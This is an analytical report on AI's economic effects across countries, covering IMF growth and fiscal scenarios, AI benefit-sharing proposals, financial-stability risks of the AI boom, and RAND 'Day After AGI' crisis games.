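Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into the IMF's model of world trade, investment and policy. They assume AI raises American productivity by either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. The low figure is about twice Acemoglu's estimate. The table shows the increase in GDP after ten years if every country has unrestricted access to AI.

| | Low productivity growth | High productivity growth |
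|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| World | 1.3% | nearly 4% |

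The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American figures, 1.9% and 5.6%. China gains less than its preparedness would suggest because much of its economy is manufacturing, where fewer workers do jobs exposed to AI. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may understate China's gain, since AI could also improve factory robots.

These effects are small. In the high case, the income of low-income countries relative to the United States falls by 2.6% over a decade, and a good trade policy or a bad drought could easily matter more. But in both cases, the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. If that ratio also held in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where US GDP rises by 32%, low-income countries would gain 16% and their relative income would fall by about 12%. The ratio might not hold, and the formula was not built for AI that powerful.

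Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, study short-run growth in 56 economies and 16 industries. Their study comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. According to *Who benefits from generative AI*, a SUERF brief on the study, the differences between countries raise the possibility that AI could slow poorer economies' progress in catching up. The study is not fully independent support, because it also uses the IMF index to measure readiness. It takes each industry's exposure from American data. If the index misjudges which countries can use AI, both studies will share the error.

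### How much of the gap policy could close

Cerutti and colleagues also model a scenario in which export controls and shortages halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. GDP in these countries rises by about 1 percentage point less, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging economies lose more than low-income countries because they were better placed to use the technology.

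The better-preparedness scenario raises each poorer group to the level of its best performer. Emerging Asia goes from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63, the group that includes Latin America goes from 0.50 to Chile's 0.59, and low-income countries go to 0.48. The gap with the United States narrows but remains large. As a rough estimate, if halving the productivity gain lowers GDP by about 1 point, then raising it by 18–26%, as these reforms would, should add about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The poorer groups trail the United States by 2.2 to 2.7 points, so the reforms would close about a fifth of the gap.

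That is a modest gain from a very ambitious reform programme, since Nigeria would have to raise its score by about 40% to reach 0.48. Most of the listed reforms are still worth making, because broadband, schools and competent regulators bring benefits whether or not AI does.

The restricted-access case also gives some evidence on spillovers. If losing half of their own productivity gain lowers poorer countries' GDP by about 1 point, the full gain should add about 2 points. Their GDP rises by about 3 points without the restriction, so the remaining point presumably comes from trade and investment with richer countries that are growing faster. Spillovers in the other direction are weak, since GDP in advanced economies and China hardly changes when poorer countries lose access. Cerutti and colleagues call wider access a potential win-win, but by their own figures rich countries would gain very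 little.

### What a high score leaves out

The index measures readiness to adopt AI, not readiness for large economic disruption. In the formula, more preparedness always means more output. The model assumes that there is no unemployment and that workers move easily between sectors, and it leaves out inequality within countries. Fast adoption therefore does no damage in the model.

Canada and Norway both score 0.71 for readiness to adopt AI. But Norway's government owns an investment fund worth several times the country's annual output, with shares in companies around the world. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, the Norwegian state would receive part of what its workers lost. Canada's government depends much more on taxing wages, so Canada is much less prepared for a collapse in payroll.

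A measure of resilience would need different inputs: what share of public revenue comes from wages, how many workers unemployment insurance covers, how fast the state can pay every household, how much more it can borrow, and how much export income depends on work that AI could do. Some of the IMF's labour policy indicators may overlap with these, but they are only part of one of four components.

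Adopting AI helps protect workers, because a country that gains nothing from AI has nothing to compensate them with. A state with good digital systems can also deliver money faster. But having the means to compensate people doesn't ensure that a government will do it, and the index doesn't measure whether it would.

### When low wages no longer attract work

For decades, countries have usually escaped poverty by exporting. A country with low wages attracts factories that make clothes or assemble electronics for richer markets. Workers leave farms for better-paid jobs, firms learn from their foreign customers, and the country earns the foreign currency it needs to buy machinery. Automation threatens this strategy because it makes low wages less of an advantage.

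Suppose the labour in a jacket costs $6 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and importing the jacket adds $2 in shipping and delays. Making it abroad saves $3. If machines then cut the labour required by 70% in both countries, the labour costs fall to $1.80 and $0.30. The difference of $1.50 no longer covers the $2 cost of importing, so production moves back to the rich country. The poor country loses the factory even though its wages are as low as before and it has access to the same machines.

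Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in a model of robotics, that robots that replace unskilled labour can benefit advanced economies while reducing GDP in developing ones. Such robots may be some way off, but exported office work is vulnerable sooner because AI can already do parts of it and nothing has to be shipped. The Philippines and India both earn a great deal from call centres, bookkeeping and software work for foreign clients, and a client that replaces a call centre with AI does not need to hire workers in another country instead.

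The IMF's exposure figures suggest the same thing, although Cerutti and colleagues use them to estimate gains. In emerging Asia, 18% of jobs in ordinary traded industries such as farming and manufacturing are highly exposed, compared with 72% in the group that includes finance, information technology and professional services. The researchers model this high exposure as a large opportunity to raise productivity, which is reasonable for a bank that serves local customers. But for a firm that only does office tasks cheaply for foreign clients, the 72% may be closer to a measure of how much business it could lose.

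Exchange rates could add to the pressure on emerging and low-income countries. In the model, AI raises productivity especially strongly in American services that are not traded internationally, such as health care and education. Their prices fall relative to prices abroad, the dollar weakens in real terms, and American exports become cheaper. The dollar falls most against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries, so their exporters would face tougher competition even in products that AI does not affect. Cerutti and colleagues expect this effect to be modest.

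Export-led development may still work. Richer customers buy more, and in the American scenarios a boom in cognitive work raises the pay of people who do everything else. AI could also let a small firm in Ghana sell engineering or legal services that it could never have staffed before. Countries can sometimes skip steps in the old sequence, too. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of Kenya's mobile payment system M-Pesa, which spread financial services to people without bank branches. M-Pesa is a weaker precedent for exports, though, because it did not have to find foreign buyers.

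The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) treats short-run adoption separately from poorer countries' long-run place in the global AI economy. The distinction is useful because training office workers to use AI may raise their output for several years even if their industry later disappears.

### Buying AI from abroad

Countries that mostly buy AI services also lose income to foreign suppliers. For example, if an insurer replaces claims staff who earn 100 in total with a foreign AI service that costs 40, its profits rise by 60, wages fall by 100, and 40 leaves the country. National income is 40 lower until the staff find other work. If they find jobs that pay 60 in total, the country ends up 20 better off. At the tax rates used earlier (30% on wages and 15% on capital income), the government loses 30 in wage tax and collects 9 more on profits, and it can't easily tax the 40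 paid abroad. In a country that produces its own AI, the 40 would still be part of national income.

The IMF model leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of firms, so it can't show this loss. Its finding that every region gains is therefore weak evidence about how countries that buy most of their AI would fare.

The higher the price of AI, the worse the problem. If competition between suppliers cut the fee from 40 to 5, only 5 would leave the country, and buying AI would be much like buying any other cheap import. If one or two companies controlled the market, they could charge nearly the full wage and keep most of the saving. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* describes work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute that divides the world into a "Compute North" that owns the essential hardware and a "Compute South" that has to rent it. The owners have an advantage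 in setting both prices and rules. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* records a workshop where panellists said that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power.

Open models are the main reason for optimism here. Cerutti and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model that reportedly cost much less than its rivals'. In December 2026 the best openly released models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. A model a few months old is probably good enough for processing insurance claims, and because a firm can switch to an open one, suppliers are limited in what they can charge. But the firm still needs chips and electricity to run it, and the leading companies have no obligation to keep their future models open.

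### What sharing the benefits would involve

Several groups of researchers have proposed that the countries and companies that gain most should share the benefits across borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the British research centre GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider benefits. The term covers sharing money, access to AI models, or computing power, and each option has a drawback.

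Money is the most flexible form of aid. A government could spend it on cash payments, schools or its own data centres, and it carries little direct security risk. But money alone would not help a country use AI. Access to models is cheaper to provide, and a supplier can monitor it for misuse. The supplier can also withdraw it, so the recipient remains as dependent as before. Computing power offers the most independence. It therefore raises the greatest security concern, since a government could use the same chips to develop cyberweapons.

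The workshop panellists wanted countries to buy computing power jointly, much as Gavi pools poor countries' demand for vaccines to negotiate a lower price. The analogy seems only partly right, because computing hardware goes out of date in a few years and needs a constant supply of electricity. The panel also discussed whether countries need hardware on their own soil or remote access would be enough.

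Access of any kind also helps only where people can use it. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that the effect on poorer countries depends on what is holding them back, and recommends funding AI tools together with the local infrastructure and skills needed to use them. For example, a clinic that has run out of malaria drugs gains little from an AI that diagnoses malaria perfectly. The IMF's formula also multiplies access by preparedness, so sharing access alone would do more for Malaysia than for Laos, which is less prepared.

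In the IMF's high case, the United States gains 5.4%. By a rough estimate from the IMF's figures, raising the two poorest groups' gains to that level would cost the advanced economies about 0.2% of world GDP a year by the tenth year, or around 7% of their own gains from AI. Including emerging economies other than China would raise the cost to nearly a fifth of those gains. The first sum is affordable, but voters would probably not accept the second.

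### The moral case for paying

The DeepMind Institute's *The case for global benefit from AI* (2026) is part of a growing literature on why anyone should pay to spread AI's benefits. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started the institute as a platform for essays, which do not represent Google's official view. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, a paper that Google DeepMind lists among its publications, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have an opportunity to benefit. They treat who should govern the technology as a separate question.

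Inventors can choose whether to share their inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let competitors use the design without paying royalties. AI, however, is harder to give away than a seat belt design because every use of it requires computing power.

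Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, three of which bear most directly on who should pay:

- *Human rights.* The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If people need a technology to obtain adequate food, health or education, they have a claim to it. The claim runs out once those needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary in this sense.
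- *Beneficence.* If someone can do an enormous amount of good at little cost to themselves, they ought to do it. The obvious objection is that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build. They reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gain, and that well-designed institutions could still leave inventors with a return.
- *Luck.* A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. People with good fortune therefore have a duty to make the world fairer, and technology is one way to do it.

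They also argue that new technology draws on knowledge that people around the world have built up together, and that unjust global institutions have helped keep some countries poor.

The reply on cost is the least convincing of these. A company that spends hundreds of billions on data centres has to repay its investors, and a large benefit to strangers doesn't help it do that. If sharing reduced the expected return enough, the company would build less and there would be less to share. This is a reason to put the duty on governments, which can tax the gains after they appear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for this, since on one of the views of human rights they discuss, the duty falls on states first.

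Another objection is that rich countries could send money and let recipients decide whether AI is what they need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that aid often comes with conditions and distortions, and that mobile phones have helped poor countries without these problems. But phones spread largely because people found them worth paying for, so the example supports making technology cheap at least as well as it supports a duty to provide it.

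### Why rich countries might agree

Moral arguments have not been enough to end extreme poverty, and the IMF's results suggest that rich countries would lose little output by doing nothing. Some proposals therefore offer rich countries something in return for sharing the benefits of AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government could use money or monitored access to its best models to secure international agreements on AI. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a December 2025 paper from Oxford, combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A country would accept limits on the AI it builds in exchange for some of the benefits of AI built elsewhere.

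Sharing AI's benefits in exchange for cooperation is easier to explain to a sceptical legislature than charity, but morally it would favour the wrong countries. A state with its own AI programme, or one that makes a vital part for chip factories, can demand a lot in return for cooperating, while Laos and Cameroon have very little to withhold. GovAI lists inclusive growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage as separate motives for sharing, and these can conflict. For example, access that the United States can switch off serves American diplomacy well but does nothing for the recipient's independence.

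Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* raises a more basic problem, that people disagree about what "sharing" and "benefits" mean. A company could describe a free chatbot as benefit sharing, while a finance minister whose country has just lost an export industry might mean a share of the profits. A free chatbot would not replace the lost tax revenue, so an agreement would have to specify which of these it covers.

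## What finance ministries and central banks would face

A country can gain from AI in the long run and still get into trouble on the way, because interest rates, share prices and tax revenue may all move before output does. In December 2025 the IMF held a scenario exercise on what this would mean for the people who manage public money. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues reported the results in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (IMF Note 2026/002, April 2026). They argue that governments should treat AI as an economy-wide transition, and that much of the financial danger may come before the gains.

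### How the IMF ran the exercise

The exercise took up the second day of a workshop that the IMF organised with Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia. The programme, the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a closed half-day session under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Windfall Trust, which works on AI's economic effects, helped develop the scenarios.

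Participants split into six groups of seven or eight, and each group discussed one scenario and a few topics, such as capital flows or financial stability. They first worked out what would happen if governments kept their existing policies, then what governments would probably do or ought to do. Barhoumi and colleagues report around 50 participants in the main text but about 45 (30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders) in an appendix. The lower figure is probably right, since six groups of seven or eight make 42 to 48 people.

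In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. That is more than AGI requires, since AGI covers only cognitive work. The timeline comes from the heads of leading AI companies and is much faster than the typical economic forecast. What differs is how quickly AI spreads:

- In *baseline diffusion*, it spreads slowly and unevenly. Regulation, job protection, public hostility and a shortage of infrastructure hold it back. In 2027 investors begin to doubt the returns, and firms that raised money to build data centres get into difficulty.
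- In *runaway diffusion*, AI agents help to drive adoption, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with few or no employees. Nobody takes strong steps to slow this down.

Participants did not estimate how far inflation, debt or defaults would rise, or how likely either scenario is. Readers can't tell whether a claim came from a central bank economist or someone at an AI company, or how many participants disagreed. None of the outside institutions on the participant list is a finance ministry or a commercial bank, and all are American or Canadian except London-based Google DeepMind. The views in the note are those of Barhoumi and colleagues, not necessarily those of the IMF. The exercise is therefore most useful as a list of possible problems, each of which needs checking against other evidence.

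### Inflation and the neutral interest rate

A central bank raises interest rates when the economy is overheating and cuts them when it is weak. Rapid automation would make it hard to tell which is happening. Firms that automate can produce more, which pushes prices down. Building data centres and power stations uses up labour, materials and electricity, which pushes prices up. People who lose their jobs spend less, which also pushes prices down. Barhoumi and colleagues don't predict which effect would be strongest.

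Suppose AI makes 40% of what households buy 8% cheaper over a year, while the price of everything else, such as rent, food and electricity, rises by 7%. Average inflation is then 1% (0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 8). A central bank with a 2% target would normally cut interest rates, even though most of what households buy has become 7% more expensive.

High unemployment is usually a sign that the economy could produce more without overheating. That would no longer hold if machines did most of the work, because a shortage of chips or electricity could limit output and drive up prices while millions of people were looking for jobs.

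So far, AI seems to be pushing prices up. In November 2026 the IMF's spokesperson, Julie Kozack, named demand from AI investment and data centre construction as one of two main contributors to US inflation, along with the rise in energy prices caused by the Iran war, according to bdnews24's *IMF monitoring AI developments, too early to say if AI reassessment underway* (2026). She said the Federal Reserve would have to keep its policy restrictive. This fits *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, an October article in which the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), describes the AI boom as a boost to demand now and to supply later.

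Central banks also need to estimate the *neutral interest rate*, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from growth and inflation. If the neutral rate is 3%, a central bank that sets its own rate at 3.5% is restraining the economy slightly. If AI investment has raised the neutral rate to 5%, the same 3.5% is a strong stimulus, and the bank may not find out until inflation picks up.

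AI could lower the neutral rate instead, if income shifts to rich people who save most of it, or if workers save more because they fear losing their jobs. Barhoumi and colleagues expect more uncertainty about the rate's level and volatility. They also think interest rate changes may affect the economy less than they do now, so a central bank could misjudge the problem and then find its main tool weaker than expected.

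### Why borrowing costs could rise before growth

Long-term interest rates could go up years before AI raises output, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who think AI may kill everyone also have little reason to save, which pushes rates up too.

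The usual formula for this is

*r = ρ + γc*

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *c* is the growth they expect in consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 4% raises the interest rate from 3% to 5%. If *γ* is 2, the rate rises by four points instead of two.

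Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The argument works well if growth means more of the goods people already buy. If it means goods that nobody can buy yet, such as a cure for dementia, people might save more to afford them later. The formula also treats everyone alike. A shareholder who expects a boom may borrow against it, but an accountant who expects to lose her job in the same boom will probably save.

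At the time of the workshop, interest rates gave little sign that investors expected extremely fast growth. By October 2026, rising government bond yields were adding to the pressure on public finances, according to Rodrigo Valdes, head of the IMF's fiscal department, quoted in AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). Expectations about AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may war, inflation and heavy government borrowing, and the yields alone don't show which of these were responsible.

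### What this does to public debt

A government's debt grows or shrinks relative to the economy according to

*new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + p*

where *i* is the average interest rate on the debt and *g* is the growth rate of the economy, both including inflation. The last term, *p*, is the primary deficit, meaning the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP.

Suppose a country has debt equal to 100% of GDP, close to the world figure of nearly 94% in 2025. Its interest rate and growth rate are both 4% and its primary deficit is zero, so the debt ratio is stable. Then investors start to expect an AI boom, and the government has to pay 6% on all its debt, while growth stays at 4% for the first five years.

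| | Debt after 5 years | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in interest or growth | 100% | 100% |
| Interest 6%, growth rises to 8% in year six | 110% | 100% |
| Interest 6%, growth rises to 6% in year six | 110% | 110% |
| Interest 6%, growth stays at 4% | 110% | 121% |
| Interest 6%, growth rises to 8% in year six, primary deficit of 2% of GDP until then | 120% | 110% |

By the fifth year, interest payments have risen from 3.8% to 6.2% of GDP. The government can reduce the extra debt only if growth eventually exceeds the interest rate, and Chow and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will. With *γ* at 1, interest rates rise by as much as expected growth, which leaves debt at 110% of GDP. The 121% figure is probably too pessimistic, since rates should fall again once investors stop expecting a boom. In the last case, the government also loses wage tax revenue and supports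 more people without jobs, so even very fast growth has not undone the damage after ten years.

Longer loans would give the government more time. If it borrowed for five years at a time and a fifth of the debt came due each year, the average interest rate would rise gradually, and debt would reach 106% after five years instead of 110%. The United States, however, has shortened the maturity of its debt, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). The average maturity of new bonds from governments with a weak "B" credit rating also fell, from 16 years in 2017 to eight in 2025.

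Many countries also have little room to absorb higher rates. Worldwide, interest payments rose from 2% to nearly 3% of GDP in four years, according to the IMF, and in low-income countries they take almost 15% of public revenue.

An AI boom abroad could raise a country's borrowing costs even if that country adopts AI slowly. The IMF estimates from data on 66 economies that when unexpectedly heavy US government borrowing pushes up American bond yields, ten-year yields in other countries rise by 80–90% as much. If expectations about AI spread in the same way, a slow adopter would get the higher interest rate without the growth, and its debt would head towards 121%. This evidence for spillovers is useful but indirect, because it concerns the effect of US borrowing rather than AI.

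Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. In the example, that extra growth would reduce debt from 100% to about 95% of GDP over ten years if interest rates stayed the same, but a half-point rise in rates would cancel the benefit.

### Job losses and bank loans

In the runaway scenario, many people lose their jobs and can't repay their debts. Banks take losses and lend less, which hurts firms and households that were still doing well. The severity depends mostly on how many borrowers lose their income at once.

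Suppose a bank has lent 100 to households, 40 of it to cognitive workers, and has 8 of its own capital to absorb losses. Half of the borrowers who lose their jobs default, and the bank loses 40% of the value of each bad loan. If cognitive workers' unemployment rate rose by 15 percentage points, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the bank would lose 1.2, a serious loss but one a sound bank would survive. If 40% of *all* borrowers lost their jobs, which is more like the runaway scenario, the bank would lose all 8 of its capital.

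The smaller loss could easily grow. Well-paid office workers tend to live in the same few cities, and if many of them have to sell their homes at once, house prices fall and banks recover less on each loan. Barhoumi and colleagues also expect the costs of the transition to fall on established workers and borrowers, while the productivity gains go mainly to new entrants and firms that use a lot of AI. Banks have lent mostly to the established group, so they could be in trouble even while GDP is growing quickly.

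### Borrowed money in the AI boom

A financial crisis could come well before mass unemployment, because companies are already borrowing heavily to build data centres. Georgieva reports that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, issued less than 1% of investment-grade bonds two years ago and now issue 10%.

Some of the money also goes in a circle. If a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it on the hyperscaler's computing power, the investment comes back as revenue. That revenue makes the hyperscaler look stronger and helps it borrow more. If the lab then fails to attract enough paying customers, the hyperscaler loses both its stake and one of its biggest customers. Its lenders may not recover much from the equipment either, because AI hardware goes out of date quickly.

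The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that tougher competition could reduce the profits investors expect from AI, which could set off an abrupt market correction even if the productivity gains arrive. Cheap AI helps a hospital that uses it but hurts a pension fund that owns shares in the supplier. In the slow scenario of the IMF exercise, investors likewise lose confidence in 2027 although the technology keeps improving.

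Losses would spread beyond the United States because investors around the world own American shares. Georgieva said in a speech in Singapore that if AI earnings fall short, hyperscalers' debts and these foreign holdings "could turn a disappointment into a far-reaching shock" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI*). Technology exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan would also lose sales.

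The IMF measures part of this danger with *debt-at-risk*, the level that public debt has only a 5% chance of exceeding three years ahead. For the world as a whole, it is about 117% of GDP. A 20% fall in US share prices, about half the size of the correction after the dot-com boom, would add 2.4 percentage points if it also tightened financial conditions elsewhere. A prolonged war in the Middle East would add about 4 points. An AI crash that cut US share prices by 20% would therefore be a serious problem for public budgets but not an extraordinary one.

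The crash might not be so mild. In April the IMF judged that trouble among AI firms that rely on circular financing would have only a modest effect on financial stability at the time, but hyperscalers' share of the bond market has been growing. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip company Nvidia in November, its shares fell sharply while those of Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Kozack said it was too early to tell whether investors were reassessing AI more broadly.

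Central banks normally respond to a crash by cutting interest rates. They would have less freedom to do so with inflation above target, as it is in the United States.

### What the IMF economists advise

Barhoumi and colleagues understandably give central banks fairly modest advice, since they can't say whether AI would raise or lower inflation. They recommend working through several scenarios instead of relying on one forecast, and looking at other policy tools in advance. One such tool is digital money issued by the central bank, although they think this would mean rethinking what central banks are for. Small, open economies have an extra problem, because their central bank's interest rate will matter less if citizens start using private digital currencies pegged to the dollar.

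Barhoumi and colleagues advise bank supervisors to find out how exposed each institution is to industries that depend on AI, limit borrowing, strengthen banks' capital buffers and test whether banks could survive a fall in AI valuations. More controversially, they suggest that central banks may have to consider emergency loans to important financial firms that aren't banks. Because a fund that expects a rescue will take bigger risks, they would combine any such help with oversight beforehand and make investors bear some of the losses.

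Georgieva seems more confident in supervisors' existing tools. She writes that these, including capital and concentration requirements, can contain the build-up of risk. This may be right for banks, but hyperscalers are raising much of their money from bond investors, many of whom are not subject to bank rules.

AI inside the financial system brings its own risks. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026), also of the IMF, warns that many AI trading systems could react alike to the same news and cause a sudden crash. An outage at one cloud or AI provider could also hit many banks at once. He wants authorities to map which institutions depend on which providers, set minimum standards for the important ones and plan for simultaneous failures. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England have already extended their rules to cover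 such providers. Adrian advises against steering banks towards a short list of approved AI suppliers, because that makes simultaneous failure more likely.

Barhoumi and colleagues have a similar worry about competition. They want governments to keep the markets for models, data and computing power open to newcomers and to develop some AI as a public good. But complicated regulation can help the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. A government could therefore make the market more concentrated while trying to make it safer. Better data would help with almost everything else on their list. They ask for figures on AI use, investment, prices and jobs exposed to AI, across countries and in near real time.

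On international cooperation, they give most weight to taxation and AI standards, because capital and profits can move across borders and incompatible rules could split the world economy. They also call for joint work on monitoring and the order in which governments introduce policies. Adrian adds cyber defence and the resilience of shared providers. None of them asks central banks to set interest rates together.

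The evidence on finance suggests that countries could start with a narrower agreement, to share data on lending to AI companies. A supervisor in Seoul can find out what Korean banks have lent to these companies, but not what American funds have lent to them. Sharing this data would cost little, would be useful even if AGI never arrived, and would probably be easier to negotiate than a common tax.

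### AGI in the IMF's country reviews

The IMF reviews its members' economies, usually once a year, under Article IV of its founding agreement. These reviews would be a natural place to ask a finance ministry how it would cope with a collapse in wages. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly recommend that fiscal analysis include a lasting fall in the labour share, and that global monitoring treat AI as a shock that hits some countries much harder than others.

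There is little public sign that the IMF has done this for individual countries. Its topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists integrating AI into IMF surveillance among its activities but doesn't mention AGI scenarios. The summary of its review of the American economy, *United States* (2026), opens with productivity, public spending and tariffs. Its review of Saudi Arabia discusses AI as something to adopt and praises the country's progress, according to Ajel News' *IMF lauds Saudi Arabia's global leadership in AI adoption* (2026). The main alternative scenario in the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) concerns commodity and bond markets.

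AI was also not among the main risks found in an earlier review, in which IMF staff used an AI tool to list the fiscal risks in 208 country reports from 2025. The most common risks in poorer and middle-income countries were natural disasters and the debts of state-owned companies, while the leading risk in rich countries was the cost of ageing.

The IMF's growth figures for AI also imply a much smaller change than participants imagined in the exercise. Georgieva's half a percentage point a year comes to about 5% over a decade. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background paper for a meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin, cites IMF research that puts Europe's productivity gain at around 1% over five years. Both figures are much closer to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario than to their extreme one. Georgieva tells governments to re-examine their medium-term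 budget plans because AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base. But a ministry that planned only on the IMF's growth figures would see little reason to prepare for a severe fall in either.

The IMF has an opportunity to change its approach. A broad review of how it monitors economies was under way in May 2026, when Mühleisen (2026) argued in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that its guidance should be more timely and specific. The IMF could test each country by recalculating its debt with a labour share ten percentage points lower and an interest rate two percentage points higher. The calculation is easy, but publishing the results may be difficult, because a finance minister whose country did badly would worry that investors would read the report and immediately demand a higher interest rate.

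## What happens when officials rehearse an AGI economic crisis

In a crisis game, players take the roles of decision-makers, receive a briefing about an emergency and have to agree on a response. Organisers try to find out whether anyone in government has the authority to deal with the problem, and how long officials would argue before acting. A finance minister can't learn this by recalculating the country's debt on harsher assumptions, which shows only how large the problem could be.

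The main games about the economics of AGI come from RAND, a nonprofit American research institute. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Its main conclusion is that AGI could disrupt the economy and society faster than "every tool the government currently has" could respond. Unlike Anthropic's scenarios, the work does not come from a company that sells AI, and RAND paid for it from its own funds.

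### How a session runs

In the standard format of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend what the government should do. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Each scenario is an acute crisis that also marks a stage on the way to a future transformed by AI.

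The 26 games used two scenarios, one of which was an economic crisis. In the other, players acted as leaders of businesses and civil society groups, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That is 13 or 14 players per session. If the 26 games were about the same size, they filled roughly 350 seats. In two hours, a group can discover that nobody knows which department is in charge, but it doesn't have time to design a tax. With 13 players, each person can speak for about nine minutes on average, and less once the briefing is subtracted.

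RAND sorts the players' ideas into issues (problems the government would face), capabilities (what it would need in order to respond) and playbooks (plans for using the capabilities on the issues). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers another scenario in the series, lists capabilities such as better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

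For an economic crisis, the equivalent of biological surveillance might be a monthly count of jobs lost to AI. A playbook would set out who meets if the count passes a certain level, which legal powers they can use at once, and which bill they would send to the legislature. Most of this is dull administrative work, so it is better done before a crisis.

### From opening crisis to recommendations

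*Two Moonshots*, the first scenario RAND wrote up, shows how players get from a crisis to a recommendation. In the opening, China announces that it will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company announces that it already has AGI and wants immediate support from Washington.

The players have to decide how to treat the company's claim. Delay could be very damaging if the claim is true, but if it is false or exaggerated, the government would be putting public money behind a sales pitch. Girven reports that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. Over six runs, players repeatedly needed credible technical verification, a scalable way of working with leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act at short notice.

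This scenario is mainly about rivalry between states, but a finance ministry would also need technical verification. Suppose a company announces that its new system can do an accountant's job for a fifth of the salary. The ministry would want to know within days whether that is true, because the announcement alone may lead employers to stop hiring accountants. Officials could check the claim if they had an agreed test, such as the economic threshold for AGI used by the Forecasting Research Institute. Otherwise, they would have to trust the company or wait for the employment figures.

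### Job loss and the speed of government

In nearly all 26 games, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets, and describes a period in which economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse.

The loss of a whole category of jobs is harder to deal with than the same number of scattered layoffs. Unemployment insurance works best for people who will soon find a similar job. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks, or six months. The median respondent in Korinek and colleagues' survey expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, so benefits would run out about two months too early. If thousands of others were looking at the same time, the gap would probably be longer.

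Still, "every tool" seems too strong. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. That is higher than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the rise took two months instead of four years. Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, and the first payments reached households in mid-April. Some state unemployment offices took weeks or months to pay people, partly because of old computer systems, but the federal government was able to pay most households quickly.

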